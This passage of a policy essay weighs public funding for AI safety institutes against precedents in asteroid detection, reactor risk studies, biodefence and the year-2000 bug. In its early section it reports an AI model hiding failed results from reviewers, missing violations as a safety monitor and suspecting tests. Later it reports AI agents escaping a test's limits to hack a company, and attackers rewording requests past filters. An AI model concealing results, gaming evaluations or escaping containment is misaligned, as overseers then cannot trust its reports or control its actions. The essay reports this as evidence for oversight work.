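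Public alarm is another explanation. On 9 September the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had left Anthropic because he feared AI could cause human extinction. His post went viral, and the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A chancellor writing a Budget that autumn would have had good political reasons to spend more on AI safety even if no AI agent had hacked anyone.

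Judging by the sequence of events, I think the incidents were one of several causes, and an increase this large probably would not have happened without them.

 The incidents did not set the amount, since nobody published a calculation linking the two.

The package also brought the companies closer to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic are to give the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the Treasury is putting in. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but ministers who depend on a company's gift to the laboratory may find it harder to press that company on other matters.

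Some of the strongest evidence came after the funding. The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that the Prime Minister's Office cited happened in late November. That month, the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks than in the previous six months combined, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

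The case for funding had lacked a domestic figure like this since 2023, but the figure needs to be interpreted carefully because victims may report more attacks, or be quicker to blame AI, when AI is in the news. A planned law requiring essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours should make later counts more reliable.

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent their letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November, a month after the Budget. They were mostly concerned with control. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives their main evidence:

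- Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.
- GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, hid failed results from reviewers in the institute's tests.
- When the same model checked transcripts for known safety violations, it missed them in 19% of cases, and in 51% when it could also see the written reasoning.
- It suspected that it was being tested in 85% of runs.

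A company reported the first figure about itself. The others come from the institute, and they are a problem for it as well as a warning, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. De Zoete and Burnikell also wrote that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Sunak could have said the same in 2023, but with far fewer measurements to support it.

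Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the decision to found the institute looks wiser with each passing day. As a judgement about the danger, that is hard to dispute. It is less clear whether the institute has been effective, since the incidents happened after it was founded and involved companies it already worked with.

In Washington, the new risks led to new government powers sooner than to new money. The administration had asked for $28 million for the centre before the July incidents. Those incidents led members of Congress to demand urgent action, but by early December Congress had not given the centre any more money. In August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but, as Hiscott and colleagues reported, decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell which test results would lead the government to restrict a model, or whether the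 centre's work would affect that decision.

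## Planetary defence as a precedent

Since the 1990s, the United States has paid to look for asteroids that might hit the Earth, although there are no confirmed deaths from one in modern times. This makes planetary defence, the work of finding and deflecting such objects, one of the closest precedents for spending public money on a catastrophe that has not happened. British ministers arguing for an AI safety institute in 2023 preferred to talk about pandemics, nuclear war and Sputnik. Asteroids are a more useful comparison for a treasury, whether or not any official had them in mind, because NASA turned an estimate of the danger into a full cost-benefit analysis.

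### How astronomers estimated the danger

According to Chapman and Morrison's *Risk to Civilization*, some participants at a 1981 NASA workshop on asteroid impacts put the chance of an impact destroying civilisation at about 1 in 100,000 a year, but thought it could be as high as 1 in 3,000 or as low as 1 in 10 million. The top of that range is over 3,000 times the bottom. The worried and sceptical forecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute brought together to discuss AI gave estimates of its risk that differed by a factor of about 170. Early estimates of the asteroid risk were therefore at least as uncertain as estimates of AI risk are now.

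Astronomers narrowed the range by counting craters and asteroids. The dark plains of the Moon have collected craters for about three billion years, so the number of craters of each size gives an average impact rate. Telescopes provide a separate estimate, based on the number of asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit and how often each should hit. The two methods agreed well for the larger objects.

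Clark Chapman and David Morrison, two planetary scientists, published their estimate of the risk in *Nature* in 1994. They set out the working with Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk. Morrison, Chapman and Slovic (1993), in *The Impact Hazard*, defined a global catastrophe as an impact that kills more than a quarter of humanity, mostly through famine after dust blocks the sunlight. They thought an asteroid a little over 1.5 kilometres wide could do this, and that one that size or larger arrives about once every 500,000 years. They assumed 1.5 billion deaths, which gives:

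(1 ÷ 500,000) × 1,500,000,000 = 3,000 deaths a year on average

Each person's risk was therefore about 1 in 2 million a year. Ball told newspaper readers in *Beware bolts from the blue* that they were as likely to die this way as in an air crash. The averages may be similar, but air crashes kill people every year, whereas an impact on this scale has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in any given century. It would get the lowest score for likelihood and the highest for impact in Britain's National Risk Register.

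Only the first number in the calculation came from counting. The figure of 1.5 billion deaths rested on assumptions about how badly harvests would fail and how well societies would cope, and Morrison and colleagues admitted that the impact energy needed to cause a catastrophe could be ten times higher or lower than they supposed. Allowing for this, they put a person's lifetime risk between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 100,000, a wide range but one a finance ministry can still use.

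They also estimated the risk from an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs. Assuming it would kill 5 billion people and happens once in 100 million years, it would cause an average of 50 deaths a year. Almost all the expected deaths came from smaller impacts that humanity would survive, so people could agree that the search was worthwhile without deciding how much extinction matters or how to value future generations. People who want more spending on AI safety often rely much more heavily on the risk of extinction.

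### From a committee's request to a goal

The science committee of the US House of Representatives asked NASA for two studies, one on finding asteroids and one on deflecting them. NASA published the first, *The Spaceguard Survey*, in 1992. It argued that a large impact was extremely unlikely in any given year, but that the consequences would be so catastrophic that it was prudent to assess the threat and prepare for it. The UK government argued similarly in 2023 that the risks of AI needed research regardless of their likelihood. But NASA's scientists could also specify what the research would achieve. They proposed a survey to find 90% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide within 25 years.

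The astronomers Sagan and Ostro supported a search for near-Earth asteroids. They described a network of six telescopes and called the work cheap compared with many other things our civilisation does. But Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, recalled that ten years earlier there had been very little support in government outside the House committee.

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark scars, some about as wide as the Earth. On 3 August the committee asked NASA to catalogue, within ten years, the large comets and asteroids that cross the Earth's orbit. Members were already interested in the subject before the impacts, and had held a hearing on it in 1993, but the impacts showed other people that such collisions still happen.

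NASA adopted the goal only in 1998. In testimony to Congress that May, included in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects* (2003), Carl Pilcher, one of the agency's science directors, promised that NASA would find 90% of near-Earth objects over a kilometre wide within ten years. He said progress had been slow because asteroid searches had to compete with the rest of planetary science for grants awarded on scientific merit, and so received only $1–1.5 million a year. In 1997, astronomers were finding new objects at barely a tenth of the necessary rate.

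Counting asteroids is useful for safety, but it seldom wins funding when projects compete on scientific interest. Running the same tests on one AI model after another has the same disadvantage, which is a decent argument for giving it a separate budget.

### The cost-benefit study

By 2002 astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids, and NASA asked a team of specialists whether to look for smaller ones too. The team published its study in 2003. The case for funding AI safety institutes has no equivalent study.

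Finding asteroids reduces the risk of an unexpected impact. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids and, on average, one hits the Earth every 500,000 years, so the chance of an impact in the next century is 1 in 5,000. If astronomers find 900 of them and calculate that none will hit in that time, the remaining risk comes from the 100 they haven't found, and is 1 in 50,000. If one of the 900 is on course to hit, which is unlikely, people will probably have decades to deflect it.

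The team estimated the average yearly toll from each type of impact, before any search and after the one then under way.

| Type of harm | Deaths a year before any search | Deaths a year expected to remain in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Blast damage on land | 61 | 51 |
| Tsunamis | 182 | 156 |
| Global climate effects | 1,011 | 88 |
| Total | 1,254 | 295 |

The first search would remove about three-quarters of the total risk, for a few million dollars a year. A second search, to find 90% of the potentially hazardous objects over 140 metres wide, would bring the toll below 30.

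These figures are rough. The team thought the figure of 1,011 could be as low as 322 or as high as 3,065. The tsunami figures count everyone living in the flooded area, as a stand-in for property damage, and the team expected perhaps a tenth of them to die.

To compare lives with dollars, NASA's specialists took an American estimate of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, about $7 million for each death prevented, and scaled it down to $1.6 million to match average incomes worldwide. They estimated that a second search would cost between $236 million and $397 million. A simplified version of their calculation is:

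270 deaths avoided × $1.6 million = $432 million a year

The search would therefore repay its cost within about a year of being completed. The full calculation also covered property, inflation and the years before the catalogue was complete. The team ran it for 28 combinations of telescopes, under low, middle and high estimates of the danger. The benefits exceeded the costs after the first year of operation in all but a few of the low-estimate cases.

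Because the team published its assumptions, anyone can change them. If only a tenth of the people in the tsunami figures died, the yearly benefit would fall to about $220 million, and the most expensive search would pay for itself in just under two years. If Congress counted only Americans, who were under 5% of the world's population, the search would prevent about 12 deaths a year. With each death valued at $7 million, it would still pay for itself in three to five years. If deflection worked only one time in ten, the original yearly benefit of $432 million would fall to $43 million, and the search would take about nine years to pay for itself.

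That last assumption was the boldest, because nobody had yet tried to deflect an asteroid.

The team also had a conflict of interest. Its chair, Grant Stokes, ran one of the main asteroid searches, and another member ran a second. But astronomers had been revising the danger downwards. They had once estimated that there were about 2,000 asteroids over a kilometre wide, and the team put the number at about 1,100. The UK institute has a similar conflict when it reports on the dangers of AI, but outsiders can't check its estimates nearly as easily.

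### Orders without money

Universe Today reported that NASA treated the findings as preliminary. Congress nevertheless passed a law in 2005 requiring the agency to find 90% of the near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but the budget hardly changed for years. The table combines Pilcher's testimony with figures from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) and NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

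| Fiscal year | Yearly sum |
|---|---|
| Before 1998 | $1–1.5m |
| 1998 | Over $3m |
| 2002–2009 | About $4m |
| 2011–2013 | About $20m |
| 2014 | $40m |
| 2026 (request) | $304m, including $266m for a space telescope |

Even the cheapest search in the 2003 study would have cost about $16 million a year over the 15 years the law allowed, four times what NASA's whole asteroid programme was getting. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that NASA would miss the 2020 deadline for lack of resources. The council offered Congress two ways to reach the target by 2030. Using a space telescope together with telescopes on the ground would be faster, while using large ground telescopes alone would be cheaper.

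On 15 February 2013 an 18-metre asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, injuring more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. The US planetary defence budget doubled the next year, probably in part because of the explosion, although it had already risen fivefold before then. But the survey that Congress had ordered covered objects over 140 metres wide, so completing it would not have prevented the injuries.

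NASA's inspector general found in 2014 that the programme was not well run, despite its increased funding. One executive at headquarters, with no dedicated staff, oversaw 64 grants, contracts and other awards. The same person helped to choose the recipients and then judged their work, which increased the risk of error or fraud. NASA had recently given one search project $6.5 million over five years, although it was finding far fewer asteroids than before. The programme had no schedule of milestones or estimate of the cost of meeting the target set by law, and NASA agreed to produce both.

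The auditors could also show how far behind NASA was. It had found about 95% of asteroids over a kilometre wide, but only about 10% of those over 140 metres. Britain's National Audit Office had no comparable figure for the UK institute, because nobody had set the institute such a target.

In September 2022, NASA tested a way of deflecting asteroids by crashing a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. NASA had defined success as changing the time Dimorphos took to complete an orbit by at least 73 seconds, and the collision shortened it by more than half an hour. The result provided some evidence for the boldest assumption in the 2003 study, though a single test doesn't show that the method would work on every asteroid, and the method needs years of warning.

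The space telescope in the 2026 request is NEO Surveyor, which will search for dark asteroids by their heat because they are hard to see from the ground. It will cost $1.2 billion and could launch as early as autumn 2027, according to The Space Review. A private group, the B612 Foundation, tried to build a similar telescope with technical help from NASA but couldn't raise enough money. Everyone on Earth benefits from an asteroid search whether or not they pay for it, so donations were always likely to fall short.

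NASA's request for fiscal 2027 also funds the telescope, but The Planetary Society, in *The FY 2027 NASA budget request*, criticizes the agency for leaving out previous years' amounts, which makes cuts elsewhere hard to trace. AGU (2026) reported that a congressional appropriations committee proposed $283.7 million in May 2026 to keep the launch on schedule.

### Where AI is different

The rate of large impacts changes so slowly that an average over three billion years, estimated from the Moon's craters, is still a reasonable guide to the next century. AI has a record of only a few years, and the models change too fast for even that to be much of a guide.

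Astronomers can also estimate how many asteroids they have missed. If a telescope spots 50 large asteroids in a month and 40 are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80% complete. A catalogue of 800 would then mean there are about 1,000 in all. This method overestimates completeness when telescopes repeatedly detect the same bright asteroids and miss dark ones, so astronomers use simulations to correct for this.

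AI testers could estimate how many of a model's flaws they have found in the same way. If two teams attack the same model separately, and the first has already found eight of the ten flaws that the second finds, the first has probably found about 80% of all the flaws. The true share is likely to be lower, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. A bigger problem is that the estimate applies to only one model. An asteroid's orbit stays in the catalogue, so astronomers can finish cataloguing objects of each size, but testers have to start again whenever a company releases a new model.

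A model may behave differently when it detects signs of a test, and criminals look for new ways round each safeguard, whereas an asteroid doesn't react to telescopes. NASA can also observe any asteroid without permission, but the UK institute needs companies to give it access to a model before release.

Astronomers also learn quickly whether some of their predictions are right, whereas people who forecast an AI catastrophe get no such feedback. On 1 January 2014 a team in Arizona spotted an asteroid two or three metres wide. Two groups separately calculated that it would enter the atmosphere that same day, probably off West Africa, and it did.

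The largest difference may be in what people can do about a warning. Astronomers who find a dangerous asteroid would probably have decades to act, and DART is evidence that a spacecraft can move one. Testers who find a dangerous ability in an AI model may have only weeks before its release. The usual remedy is a better safeguard, but the institute's testers have kept finding ways past safeguards. Unlike asteroids, though, AI models are made by people, who could delay or withdraw a dangerous one. A government therefore has to compare the cost of AI testing with the cost of rules on what companies may build or release, a choice NASA's team never faced.

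Because of these differences, the 2003 study's returns provide no evidence about the returns from testing AI. Someone could put an AI forecast into the same formula, but the result would only be as good as the forecast.

### What the precedent supports

Part of the argument for asteroid detection also applies to AI testing. Congress paid for detection before any modern catastrophe, and NASA first tested a defence 24 years after its 1998 promise. Anyone who thinks funding the early searches was reasonable can't object to AI testing merely because nothing terrible has happened yet or because nobody has a reliable remedy. They can still object that the danger is unlikely or that testing won't reduce it.

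Evidence of high returns also has less influence on budgets than one might hope. NASA spent about $100 million on asteroid work in the 16 years after 1998, even though it had a study showing enormous returns from spending more. The British AI taskforce started with £100 million and no such study. Ministers were excited about AI's economic promise and could see other governments and large companies taking it seriously, while asteroid astronomers had little besides their calculations to support their case, at least until the Chelyabinsk meteor in 2013. So the size of an AI institute's budget is poor evidence of how strong the case for it was.

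The 2003 team's first recommendation was that NASA state its goals in terms of risk removed rather than objects found. It is easy to raise the count by finding asteroids that will never come near the Earth. NIST made the same mistake of counting output when it offered Congress a target number of AI benchmarks. An AI safety institute can't yet measure how much risk it removes, but it could report a closer measure, such as how many serious flaws companies fixed before release because of its tests.

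NASA also expects to spend less on planetary defence once its telescope is built and launched. Its 2026 budget request has funding rising to $346 million in 2027, then falling to $81 million in 2028, when the telescope should be in space. Nobody has set a similar end point for the UK institute.

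## Reactor safety, biodefence and the year-2000 bug as precedents

Astronomers could count craters to estimate the risk of an asteroid impact, but officials who worried about reactor meltdowns, biological attacks and the year-2000 computer bug had no such record of the disasters they feared. Nuclear engineers calculated the odds of a meltdown from the failure rates of pumps and valves, American security agencies relied on their own judgement about biological attacks, and programmers looked for the year-2000 fault in the code.

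### Building a probability from parts

In 1975 about 50 large commercial reactors were running in the US, and none had ever melted its fuel. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimates that reactors of that type had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). By the rule of three, 200 reactor-years without a meltdown rule out only meltdown rates above 3/200, or 1.5% per reactor per year. Engineers expected 100 reactors by about 1980, and at that rate 100 reactors would have three meltdowns every two years.

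The study began under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted nuclear power. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history by the agency's historian, AEC officials wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. They recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability. In 1972, one of their own advisers asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). The work took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million, and the NRC had taken over as sponsor by the time it was finished.

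Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which start with an unwanted event and work backwards to the component failures that could cause it. Suppose cooling water reaches a reactor through two pipes side by side, each with its own valve. The water stops only if both valves stick shut, so engineers join the two failures with an "and" gate and multiply their probabilities. If each valve sticks one time in 1,000, the chance of losing the water is:

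1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

If the valves sat one behind the other on a single pipe, the failure of either one could stop the water. Engineers would then use an "or" gate and add the two failure probabilities, which is a good approximation when both are small. The result is about 1 in 500.

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees with event trees, which start with a failure such as a burst pipe and branch according to whether each safety system works. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the cooling water then fails one time in a million, the fuel will melt in this way once in a billion reactor-years. The team added up the paths it had identified and put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction. This estimate was 300 times lower than the limit the operating record could support.

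This answer can be much too low if a single cause can disable both valves, as a flood can disable two cooling pumps. If 1 in 100 valve failures affects both valves, perhaps because a mechanic refitted both wrongly, the chance of losing the water rises from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 100,000, even though each valve is as reliable as before.

### How the estimate held up

The NRC asked outside specialists led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work of Rasmussen's team. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimate. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the estimate was too high or too low.

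Their worst example concerned control rods, which shut a reactor down. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If rods failed independently, three neighbouring ones would all fail once in a trillion attempts. If 1% of single failures took all the other rods with them, it would happen once in a million. Rasmussen's team didn't know which was closer to the truth, so they multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root:

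√(10^−12 × 10^−6) = 10^−9, or one in a billion

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two figures is about one in two million, 500 times as high.

Some specialists thought reactors were safer than Rasmussen had calculated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* concluded that his risk estimate was most likely 12 times too high and that its error bars were 13 times too narrow. The two sides therefore agreed that Rasmussen's team had been overconfident, even though they disagreed about the risk.

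In early 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and part of its core melted. Lewis's group had cited 659 reactor-years of American and foreign experience. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 3%, or 15% at the top of his stated range. The accident was therefore surprising, but a single accident was too little evidence to prove him wrong.

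Near misses provided a better test. Following one of the Lewis group's recommendations, engineers at Science Applications screened about 19,400 reports of faults at American reactors between 1969 and 1979. They picked out 169 events that could have been steps towards severe core damage and calculated how likely the remaining safety systems were to fail as well. *Board Notification*, an NRC memo (Purple, 1982), gives their result as 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, 34 to 90 times Rasmussen's figure for meltdowns. Purple stressed that this was a contractor's estimate and that changes at the plants should remove about 85% of the risk. The remaining risk would still be 5 to 14 times Rasmussen's figure.

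His team did better at identifying what would go wrong. It found that small coolant leaks and operator mistakes contributed a lot to the risk. In September 1978 Lewis's group complained that the NRC had not changed its priorities to match, and six months later a coolant leak and operator mistakes both played a part in the accident at Three Mile Island. The study also revealed a weakness in one type of valve, which plant owners fixed. I think the most useful lesson for an AI safety institute is that an analysis can show where to look for trouble even when nobody should trust its estimate of the overall probability.

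### Why AI models are harder to take apart

Engineers can list the ways a valve fails and count how often each happens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the classical method needs people to identify failures in advance. Language models work in open-ended settings, and their mistakes can be hard to spot. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adds that the method usually relies on records of past failures, which new models don't have.

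The deeper difficulty is that engineers can't test an AI model's parts separately, as they can a reactor's valves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers don't assemble a model from parts they designed and understand. They adjust billions of numbers until the whole model performs well on data. Nobody can remove the part responsible for refusing dangerous requests and test it 10,000 times on a bench.

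The safeguards around a model look more like reactor components, but they are unlikely to fail independently. A phrasing that gets past one filter may well get past the next, and an attacker can keep rewording the request until it works.

Analysts can still draw an event tree for the world around the model. For a biological attack, the branches might be whether anyone tries, whether a model gives them real help, whether they obtain the materials and whether the police notice. An institute's tests would supply the figure for one branch. Touzet and colleagues similarly describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) calls work of this kind still "nascent". Several people who wrote these papers work at SaferAI, which builds risk models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

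### Biodefence and the judgement of officials

In the autumn of 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003, and Congress passed it in 2004 with about $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. The money was for vaccines and treatments that companies wouldn't otherwise develop, because the government was the only likely customer.

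Before the health department could buy anything, the secretary of homeland security had to make a "material threat determination", a formal finding that a particular agent, such as anthrax or smallpox, threatened the American population seriously enough to affect national security. Officials based it on intelligence and on models of how many people a plausible attack would expose, but they didn't have to estimate how likely such an attack was.

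The letters showed that somebody was willing and able to use anthrax. Ministers had no such evidence for most of the AI risks they cited in 2023. But five deaths could not justify a fund of that size. At $7 million for each death prevented, $560 million a year is worth spending if it saves 80 lives a year. If vaccines and drugs would save 5,000 people in a large attack, the programme breaks even when the chance of such an attack is 1.6% a year. A material threat determination doesn't establish whether the chance is above or below 1.6%.

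The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. He died before any trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the system meant to prevent one, and paying more people to handle anthrax carries a risk. AI testing carries a similar risk, since the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in 2026 had escaped the limits of a test.

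In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security tried to calculate the risk of bioterrorism using event trees that assigned probabilities to terrorists' choices. The National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008 and advised against using it in that form. One of its main objections was that terrorists watch what defenders do and change their plans, so their choices don't have fixed probabilities the way a valve failure does. The same objection applies to event trees for the misuse of AI.

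Auditors found more ordinary failings in BioShield. Its first big contract, in November 2004, promised a small company, VaxGen, $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The health department cancelled the contract two years later, after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a trial. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits programmes for Congress, found that officials had signed the contract too early in the vaccine's development. BioShield mostly paid on delivery, so the government lost more time than money. The auditors also warned that over $100 million worth of older anthrax vaccine could expire unused each year.

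BioShield also paid for a smallpox vaccine that turned out to be useful against mpox, a related disease that spread around the world in 2022. The US had once held about 20 million doses, but nearly all had expired by the time the outbreak began, leaving only about 2,400 usable doses in its stockpile.

### The year-2000 bug

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. To work out the age of someone born in 1965, such a program would subtract 65 from 00 and get −65 instead of 35. Everyone knew when this would happen, and programmers could find the fault by reading the code or by setting a computer's clock forward to see what broke. But they couldn't easily predict how much damage the failures would do if banks, power companies and suppliers all had trouble on the same day.

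The US federal government spent about $8.5 billion on year-2000 repairs. British central departments and agencies spent roughly £400 million, not including spending by hospitals and councils. Unlike the AI institutes, these programmes had a clear measure of progress. The White House budget office tracked some 6,000 critical federal systems and reported that 92% were ready by the end of March 1999 and 99.9% by December.

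Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, though some faults got through. A laboratory computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them got wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. Programmers took the small number of failures as proof that the repairs had worked, while sceptics concluded that there had never been much danger.

The sceptics reasonably argued that Italy, Russia and other countries that started late and spent far less had no year-2000 disasters either. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this case in 2005, arguing that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever failed. Suppose checking 1,000 systems costs £10 million and 50 of them would otherwise fail. Waiting costs £5 million if each failure costs £100,000, but £50 million if each costs £1 million. On that reasoning, it made sense to check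 power stations and hospitals in advance but perhaps not every office computer.

The comparison between countries understates how useful the early spending was. Russia depended less on computers than America did. Late starters could copy methods that others had paid to develop, and when an American software company corrected a product for its customers at home, Italian customers got the corrected version too. But many small American firms had also done little and come to no harm, which is harder to explain by a country's lower dependence on computers. Quiggin was probably right that governments and companies overspent, though nobody can say by how much.

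The same difficulty will affect any attempt to judge AI safety institutes by comparing countries. If British testers persuade a company to fix a flaw, people in countries without an institute also benefit. A safe decade in one of those countries would therefore not show that Britain wasted its money.

### The five programmes compared

The AI institutes currently have most in common with biodefence, because in both fields officials have to judge what an adversary might do and have no agreed incident rate to check their judgement against. Mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses would bring the institutes closer to reactor safety.

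| Programme | Source of the likelihood estimate | Trigger for funding | Measure of progress | Could people judge its success afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid search | Counts of craters and asteroids | Requests from Congress, helped by a comet hitting Jupiter | Share of large asteroids found | Yes for the search, but only one test of deflection |
| Reactor safety | Failure rates of components, combined in fault trees | A wish to reassure the public, then Three Mile Island | Calculated risk of a meltdown, checked against near misses | Partly, over decades of operation |
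| Biodefence | No published rate; officials judged which threats were plausible | The anthrax letters, then a determination for each agent | Vaccines and drugs delivered | Hardly, without a large attack |
| Year-2000 repairs | Inspection and testing of code, with a known date | The deadline | Share of critical systems repaired | Partly, but people still dispute how much was necessary |
| AI safety institutes | Expert opinion and tests of what models can do | Hopes for growth and experts' warnings, with incidents from 2026 | Models tested and flaws found | Not so far |
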